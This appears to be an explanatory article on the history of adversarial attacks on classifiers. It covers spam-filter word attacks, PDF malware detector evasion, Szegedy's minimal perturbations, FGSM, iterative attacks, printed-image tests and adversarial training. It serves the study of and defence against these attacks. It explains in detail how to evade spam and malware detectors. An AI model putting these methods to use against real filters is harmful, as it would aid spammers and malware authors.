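# Adversarial examples: how white-box and black-box attacks on neural networks developed, from Szegedy to PGD and after

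## What an adversarial example is and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a picture of a robin that a neural network identifies correctly with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 4 parts in 255, too little for a person to notice, makes the network misclassify the bird. Researchers have studied similar evasion of spam filters since 2004, and in 2013 they found the same weakness in deep neural networks, the models behind modern image recognition. The weakness matters for security because malware authors and fraudsters have reasons to fool classifiers. It also bears on what these networks have learned, because a person still sees a robin in the altered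 picture.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The image is given as a list of numbers, x. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, its brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes Z(x), a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, F(x), by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The label, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is the first class.

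A loss function, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the network does on an image x whose true class is y, where θ is the network's parameters, or weights, which training adjusts. The common choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the true class is the first and 2.41 if it is the third.

Someone training a network uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights to change them so that the loss falls on a fixed set of images. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input image to change its pixels so that the loss rises. This second gradient has one entry for every number in the image, and an entry of 3 means that increasing that number by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. The same software computes both gradients, and they take about the same amount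 of computation.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST has grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet has much larger photographs, which researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

### Measuring the change

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, and a norm gives its size. For a list of numbers v, the general p-norm is

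‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and three cases of it, or limits of it, dominate the field. Take an image of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and change it to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The perturbation is (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0). Its L0 norm is 2, the number of values that changed. Its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, 0.4.

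The perturbation (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) also has an L2 norm of 0.5, but its L0 norm is twice as large, at 4, and its L-infinity norm is smaller, at 0.25. A limit on L0 therefore allows large changes to a few values, while a limit on L-infinity allows small changes to every value. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once in L0 however many of its three values change, so L0 figures from different papers are not always comparable.

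The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A common budget is 8/255, written this way because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. In the L-infinity norm, it allows every value to change by up to eight of those steps, about 3% of the full range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74.

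Whether a budget is small depends on the dataset. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, reports that people can often still read an MNIST digit under L-infinity noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess.

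### Two forms of the attack problem

Researchers pose the attacker's task in one of two ways. The first is to find the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The second fixes the budget in advance and looks for the highest loss within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with the same limits on the values.

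The 2013 attack on deep networks searches for the smallest change that fools the network. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attacks refined this search with gradients, and the Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), does it using only predicted labels. The fast gradient sign method instead fixes a budget for the change and takes a single gradient step to raise the loss within it. Its many-step descendants include projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used both to attack networks and to train them. A fixed budget gives the defender a definite goal, which is to keep even the highest loss within the budget so small that no permitted change fools the network.

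A smallest-change attack gives a distance for each image, so a researcher can run it once and find the success rate at any budget ε by counting the distances below ε. A fixed-budget attack shows only whether it succeeded on each image at one value of ε, so the researcher has to run it again for every other value.

Either form can be targeted or untargeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen class t. The condition C(x + δ) ≠ y then becomes C(x + δ) = t or, in the fixed-budget form, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead of raising it for y. Sometimes only one direction is useful. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse. Carlini and colleagues warn that targeting each wrong class in turn can work better than a single untargeted run, even though an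 untargeted attack should be easier because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The searches differ because the untargeted run lowers the score of the right class, while a targeted run raises the score of a wrong one. The choice of target also matters, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

### What the attacker can see

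In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and uses them to compute the input gradient directly. Black-box attackers have neither the parameters nor the gradients, and the information they do have varies considerably.

Some attackers can submit images and read back the probabilities or logits. They can estimate one entry of the gradient by changing one pixel value slightly and measuring how the scores change. This is a score-based attack, and its main difficulty is the number of queries, since a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries to estimate. Other attackers see only the predicted class. Their attacks are called label-only, or "decision-based" by Brendel and colleagues. Most small changes don't alter the predicted class, so these attackers learn something only close to the boundary between two classes. An attacker who cannot query the target at all can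 still build or download a surrogate, which is another model for the same task, and use its gradients to make adversarial examples to try on the target. This transfer attack works because an image that fools one network often fools another.

Papers differ in how they use the terms for an attacker's knowledge. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, complained that earlier papers often used the same term, whether "white-box", "grey-box", "black-box" or "no-box", for slightly different assumptions. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), has since published official definitions. Under these definitions, a white-box attacker knows the training data, architecture and parameters, and a black-box attacker has at most query access. "Gray-box" covers cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

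Researchers test defences mainly against attackers who have the model's weights, although few real attackers have a company's weights. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography under which a designer assumes that the enemy knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues add that a defence that survives white-box attack also survives black-box attack, but the converse does not hold.

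### Success rates and failed attacks

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack within a stated budget turns 540 of those 900 into errors. The attack success rate is 60%. Robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the classifier gets right under attack, is 36%, compared with 90% on unaltered images. Some papers also count images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which would raise the success rate here to 64%.

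An attack that succeeds on an image proves that an error exists within the budget, but when an attack fails, either no such error exists or the search missed it. The attacker may have stopped too early or chosen a poor step size. The defence may also have made the gradients less useful to the attacker without removing the errors, a fault known as gradient masking. As Mądry and colleagues concede, nobody can be certain that a given attack has found the worst case. The 36% is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, which could be far lower. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 published defences that three later papers showed to be weaker than reported.

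Random testing gives even less assurance. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding such an input. A proof can rule out errors for a particular image and budget, but the available methods often require a network designed with the proof in mind. Guarantees are also rare for attackers. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) note in *Contract And Conquer* that known black-box attacks do not guarantee success, and they present one that must succeed within a fixed number of rounds if the surrogate meets certain conditions.

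### What small norms leave out

All of this uses a small norm as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that norms are convenient to program and to study mathematically. But a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, as Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) point out in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*.

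Two images can look alike even when the measured distance between them is large. A person barely notices a slight rotation or shift, though it changes nearly every pixel. Sharif and colleagues give two altered CIFAR-10 images that still looked like the originals but had an L0 distance of at least 3,010 out of 3,072 values, an L2 distance of at least 15.83 and an L-infinity distance of at least 0.87. The budgets in common use are far too small to include such images. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that networks trained to withstand L-infinity changes still fail on small rotations and shifts. Attacks with stickers, fake eyeglasses or 3D-printed objects are hard to describe mathematically at all.

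A small perturbation budget also isn't sufficient to keep an image looking the same to people. In one of their online studies, Sharif and colleagues changed about 4% of the pixels in MNIST digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, and chose the pixels to mislead people as well as the network. Participants named the original digit only 3% of the time. This shows what the budget allows, but they note that published adversarial examples may well be imperceptible.

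If a budget is large enough to turn a 3 into a 5, a network that keeps answering 3 is wrong, even though its answer is counted as correct. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such a change with 20 pixels. They also tested an MNIST network that had been proven to keep the original label on 87% of test images under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. On images that the researchers altered by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human labellers 12% of the time, which is about chance. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed only that the network's answer would stay the same, even when the correct label had changed. These MNIST budgets are more than ten times 8/255, and the finding does not show that 8/255 can change what a photograph depicts.

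A better measure of distance is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, since one could use it to label any new image by its nearest neighbour. A behavioural experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with the point at which people just notice a difference. Pixel norms, a standard index of structural similarity and distances computed inside a neural network all failed to match it.

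Gilmer and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that real attackers seldom need to be subtle. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture because the viewers do not mind, and a spammer writes the whole message. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case. A later study of a commercial phishing-page detector, described by NIST, is consistent with this view. Researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 pages that the detector had marked uncertain, and found that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

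Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits match real threats poorly. They defend the limits because they are precise enough for one researcher to refute another, and because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. In March 2026, Chistyakova and Pautov still used the L-infinity limit as their measure of invisibility.

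## 2004 to 2013: evading spam and malware filters, and the discovery in deep networks

### Good words in spam

Most spam filters of the early 2000s were linear classifiers. Each word had a weight, and the filter blocked a message if the weights of its words added up to more than a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, a word's weight was the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so words typical of legitimate mail had negative weights. A spammer could therefore leave the sales pitch unchanged and append such words to lower the total. If a message was 2 points over the threshold, adding three words with weights of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 would get it through.

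In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) turned this trick into an optimisation problem. They assigned a penalty to each change to a message and looked for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that would get it past a naive Bayes filter. This is the smallest-change form of the attack, with the total penalty in place of a norm. When every added word has the same penalty, the attacker adds the words with the most negative weights first. They tested the attack on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages without the attack, and all 481 when the attacker could add up to 20 words to each.

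Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounted for this attack, and it missed only 93. In further rounds, the attacker trained a new naive Bayes filter on the current filter's decisions and attacked that copy. The contest never settled, because words that had helped spam get through came to look suspicious, the attacker dropped them, and they then became useful again.

Real spammers don't have the filter's weights, but Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that they can do nearly as well without them by sending messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time, until the filter accepts it. The result is close to the decision boundary, so the attacker can then measure how far each of the other features has to move to flip the label, which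 reveals the relative weights. For features that can take any value, the method finds an evasion within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible change, for any small tolerance ε. For words that are either present or absent, with every change counted equally, it needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek tested the effect of adding words to spam on filters trained with 500,000 messages from Hotmail users. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Words that were common in public news articles and rare in spam worked much better, and adding 112 of them got half of the blocked messages past a naive Bayes filter without any queries. With about 62,000 queries to find the best words, 29 were enough. A second filter, a form of logistic regression,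 missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but nine well-chosen words could defeat this filter, which relied more heavily on a few words with large weights. Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective.

### The belief in nonlinear classifiers

These attacks work because a linear filter gives a word the same weight in every message. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of adding a feature depends on the other features, and researchers began to think this would make evasion much harder.

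Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013). They compared two support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The linear SVM adds up weighted features, as a spam filter does. The other uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to stored training files, so its boundary can curve.

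The attacker knew the models completely but could only add content to a malicious PDF, since removing content might break it. Adding the features with the most negative weights defeated the linear SVM but not the one with an RBF kernel. Šrndić and Laskov then took the file that the RBF model rated most confidently as benign and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious examples. The linear SVM's detection accuracy fell to about 50%. The RBF model missed 28 files before the attack and 30 after it. Šrndić and Laskov had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

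In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) reply that this attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple to fool nonlinear ones. An attacker can use the gradient of the classifier's score to find which features to change, without inverting the transformation. The gradient can be computed whether the boundary is flat or curved.

### Descending the classifier's score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, built an attack on this idea. It works on any classifier with a differentiable score g(x), where a positive score means "malicious" and a negative one "legitimate". Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker tries to

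minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance and d_max is the budget. The attacker pushes the score as low as the budget allows, because a defender could catch a sample that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Take a step of fixed size in the opposite direction, so that the score falls.
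3. If the new point is farther than d_max from x⁰, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until the score stops falling.

This is projected gradient descent, four years before Mądry and colleagues applied it to deep networks. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights and never changes. For an RBF SVM, it is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ),

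where the xᵢ are stored training samples, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious sample and −1 for a benign one, αᵢ is the sample's learned weight, and γ sets how quickly its influence fades with distance. A downhill step therefore moves x away from nearby malicious samples and towards nearby benign ones.

Descent can still fail. In regions with no training data, nothing has constrained the classifier's score, and the attacker may get stuck on a flat stretch where the score is still positive. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to ordinary benign samples:

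minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), with the same limit on distance.

The sum runs over n benign samples the attacker holds. The function k is largest when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. They illustrated the effect on a linear SVM that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With λ at 0, the attack turned a 3 into an image that the classifier called a 7 but that hardly resembled one. The result looked like a mixture of the two digits when λ was 10. The extra term makes the attack's path longer, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

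They considered two attackers. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the trained model. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the classifier's type and the features it uses, but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar samples, gets labels for them from the target, trains a surrogate on this data and runs the descent on the surrogate. From 2016 onwards, attacks that use a surrogate to fool a deep network follow the same plan.

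The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, half of them for training. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe the objects in a file. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any. Biggio and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files.

The linear SVM almost always failed after 5 to 10 keyword additions. Usually the attack kept adding one keyword, /Linearized, until it reached the limit for that feature. The RBF SVM withstood more changes before it failed. Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust, because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary and the descent stopped after a few steps. When the attack included the benign-sample term, it evaded the neural networks far more often and also did better against an RBF SVM. The networks had seemed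 robust because the search failed, an early case of what researchers later called gradient masking.

Limiting the attacker's knowledge made little difference. Without the extra term, an attacker using a surrogate trained on only 100 samples succeeded slightly less often than one with perfect knowledge. The attack produces a list of keyword counts rather than a working file, but an attacker can easily raise many of these counts, for example by inserting comments. Biggio and Roli report that Šrndić and Laskov later used this attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

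### The smallest change that fools a deep network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what deep networks learn, and had no attacker in mind. Researchers generally assumed that a network which recognises an object will also recognise it after a tiny change to the picture. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong class l for an image x and looked for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm that would produce it. The label either changes or it doesn't, so the requirement that it become l has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a penalty:

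minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here c sets how heavily the objective penalises changes to the image. If c is too high, the optimiser barely changes the image and the label stays the same, while a value that is too low changes the label with a larger perturbation than needed. The attack therefore uses a line search, solving the problem for a series of values of c. The paper describes this as a search for the smallest c that works, but the smallest change comes from the largest c that still produces class l.

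For each value of c, they used a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their allowed range. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. If the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, this procedure would find the smallest change that fools the network. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and the optimiser may settle in one that is not the lowest. The image it finds still fools the network, but a smaller change may exist.

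The attack succeeded on every image and every network they tried. One network was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. The paper shows randomly chosen photographs beside altered copies that look the same but that AlexNet labels "ostrich". Across 64 such examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. Here and below, the size of a change is its root mean square over all pixel values.

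Random noise was far less harmful than adversarial changes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, added independently to each pixel, made MNIST digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

### Examples that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then tested whether examples made on one model would fool another. The table gives some of their results on MNIST training images, as the percentage each model misclassified. The model named 100-100-10 has two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs. The autoencoder model classifies digits from features learned without labels.

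| Examples made on | Linear classifier | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder model | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| 100-100-10 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| 200-200-10 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder model | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
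| Gaussian noise, 0.3 | 15.6% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

The 100-100-10 network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made on the 200-200-10 network, but none of the images altered with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, which was a larger change. It made no errors on the unaltered training images, so the attack caused all of these errors. The 200-200-10 network misclassified only 6.6% of the examples made on the 100-100-10 network.

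These comparisons depend on the size of the change. It took an average change of 0.14 to make a heavily regularised linear classifier, trained with a strong penalty on large weights, misclassify every example. Those examples also fooled the 100-100-10 network 48.1% of the time and the autoencoder model 34.4% of the time.

These models might have shared errors because they had all learned from the same images. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network on the other. They then altered test images to fool one of the first two, a 100-100-10 network. The altered images fooled the other network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, but the network trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, compared with its ordinary test error of 2.1%. When they increased the size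 of the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for noise of the same size. Training on different images reduced transfer considerably but did not prevent it.

### Rare pockets and the cost of training

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that a network can do well on test images but fail on near-copies of them because adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability. A random test image almost never falls in one, but the pockets are spread so densely, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, that there is one close to virtually every image. The researchers said they did not know how common the pockets were.

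This picture does not explain why networks trained on different images should have pockets in the same places. It also fits badly with their own result for a linear classifier, which has flat boundaries and therefore no pockets. An average change of 0.062 was enough to fool that classifier on every image, about the same as for the deeper networks. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that started from linear behaviour instead.

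Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. They suggested penalising these limits during training because a small enough product would rule out adversarial examples, although a large one does not prove that they exist.

They also trained on adversarial examples, keeping a pool of them that they mixed into the MNIST training set and constantly replacing some with new ones. For a 100-100-10 network, test error on unperturbed images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. Test error improved only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers, and examples for the higher layers seemed the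 most useful.

The method required too much computation for routine training. An ordinary training step computes the gradient once for a batch of images. Each adversarial example required a full L-BFGS run for every value of c tried, and each run computed the gradient many times. The examples also had to be replaced as the network changed. Training on adversarial examples became practical only with an attack that needed much less computation.

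### Who was first

Biggio and Roli trace the study of adversarial examples to the spam papers of 2004 and 2005. Many papers date it from the work of Szegedy and colleagues, which appeared at a conference in 2014, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. They describe the two gradient attacks of 2013 as parallel discoveries that began from different questions. Both co-wrote the 2013 malware paper, so they have a stake in this history.

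The record supports Biggio and Roli on the methods. Dalvi and colleagues had already posed the problem of evading a classifier with the least effort, and Biggio and colleagues had used gradients, projection and surrogates against nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks. But Biggio and Roli also credit the malware paper with the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers, although its MNIST target was a linear SVM. They call its surrogate experiment the first to show transfer, at least between copies of the same algorithm trained on different data. However, Dalvi and colleagues had attacked a learned copy of a spam filter nine years earlier, and Lowd and Meek had fooled Hotmail filters with words chosen from public text.

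Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" and showed that changes too small to notice could make leading image classifiers fail. They also measured how often these examples transferred between networks with different structures and separate training data. The earlier work on spam and malware had given no reason to expect that an imperceptible change could make a network label a photograph of something else an ostrich.

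Biggio and Roli also object to testing security by searching for the smallest change that causes an error. They argue that this search suits a study of how sensitive networks are, but that a security test should look for the most confident error within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

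## 2014 to 2017: attacks from a single gradient step, and why training on them failed

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow L-BFGS search with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient per image. This made it practical to train large networks on adversarial examples. The trained networks withstood FGSM, but attacks that took several smaller steps could still fool them almost every time.

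### Why the sign of the gradient

FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the image within the budget. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then for a small perturbation δ

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

An L-infinity budget of ε keeps each δᵢ between −ε and ε but sets no limit on their total, so the attacker can choose each one separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation for the linear approximation is therefore

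δ = ε · sign(g),

where the sign function turns every positive entry into 1 and every negative entry into −1. The attacker adds δ to the image and clips any value that leaves the permitted range.

Suppose the gradient is (3, −0.5, 0.1) and ε is 0.01. FGSM changes the three values by 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, which raises the approximate loss by 0.036. A step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.01, would raise it by only 0.031, because it would barely change the second and third values. Under an L2 budget, the gradient's direction would be best.

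### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas some researchers had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so adding a perturbation δ shifts it by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If each pixel can change by at most ε and the n weights have an average absolute value of m, an attacker can shift the score by εmn by giving each pixel's change the same sign as its weight. With ε fixed, this shift grows with the number of pixels.

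A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 8/255, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the score is the gap between two logits, the same shift in the opposite direction nearly closes a gap of 1. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller. This is why random noise affects networks much less than adversarial changes of the same size.

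Designers keep deep networks close to linear because this makes them easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If such a network is nearly linear around each image, an attack designed for a linear model should work on it too.

On MNIST with ε at 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network to 89.4%. A maxout network's hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images, so this ε is not on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

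The linear view also offered a reason for transfer. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased ε along the FGSM direction for one digit, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, not the tiny scattered pockets Szegedy and colleagues had proposed. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in another. When a linear classifier and a maxout network both misclassified an example generated using the maxout network, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

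### Where the linear explanation falls short

Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis did not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that transferred to other models. An RBF network, which is nonlinear and responds strongly only to inputs near stored centres, still mislabelled 55.4% of FGSM examples, although its average confidence in these mistakes was 1.2%.

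Later measurements on ImageNet were harder to reconcile with the linear explanation. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found that taking many small steps instead of one raised the error rate of Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, from 65% to 78% at a budget of 16/255. If the loss were linear across the whole budget, one step would find the worst change and further steps would add nothing.

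Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, measured the gap on an ordinary Inception v3. A one-step attack reached on average only 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations averaged 0.13, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. This is far more agreement than two random directions would show in so many dimensions, but a linear loss would give 1. The argument about dimensions explains how changes too small to see can add up to a large effect, but it does not show that the gradient at the original image points to the worst change, which training on FGSM examples depends on.

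### Repeated small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, replaced the one large step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at the original image, x₀ = x, and recomputes the gradient after every step:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xₖ, y))).

After each step, the clip function brings every pixel back to within ε of its original value and within the valid range for an image. This is the L-infinity version of the projection that Biggio and colleagues had used against malware detectors. The step size α was 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε on the same scale, so an ε of 8 gave 10 steps and an ε of 16 gave 20.

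An untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces a dull mistake, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version, which picks the class that the network considers least likely for the original image and lowers the loss for that class:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(θ, xₖ, t))), where t is the least likely class.

Even at small budgets, this iterative least-likely-class attack made Inception v3 misclassify most of the images it had previously classified correctly. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budget tested, but larger budgets reduced it little further until ε exceeded 32, where the perturbation begins to look like heavy noise.

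### Photographs of printed images

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can give the network an image file directly. But robots and phone apps get their images from a camera, which might blur away a finely tuned perturbation. To test this, Kurakin and colleagues printed original and altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and cropped the photos automatically. They did not carefully control the angle or distance, or do anything to help the perturbations survive.

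The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 at ε = 16 on 102 randomly chosen images for each attack. The last column gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the network classified correctly after they were printed and photographed.

| Attack | Photos of original images | Altered files | Photos of altered images | Attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
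| BIM | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that worked best on image files worked worst once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which this process destroys more easily. In a second test, they selected images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing. As one would expect, this helped FGSM, and printing and photographing undid only 5.1% of its attacks. But the share undone rose to 60.0% for BIM and 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack, apparently because these iterative attacks had reached high confidence by fitting the pixels too closely to the exact image file.

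Simulated changes to the images gave the same ranking. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of the iterative ones. The experiment used the model's own weights, but some of the printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different network. Because the attacks weren't adjusted for the camera, these success rates are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

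### Training on one-step examples

For adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues used an equal mix of two losses:

½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y)), y).

They recomputed the perturbations as the weights changed, so the examples always targeted the current network. A larger maxout network trained this way averaged 0.78% test error on unaltered MNIST digits, compared with 0.94% for their earlier network without adversarial training. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left error on FGSM examples at 86% or more, as expected from the argument that the effects of random signs tend to cancel out.

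Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, training Inception v3 on 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial examples made by a single step towards the least likely class. They drew ε at random for each image, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

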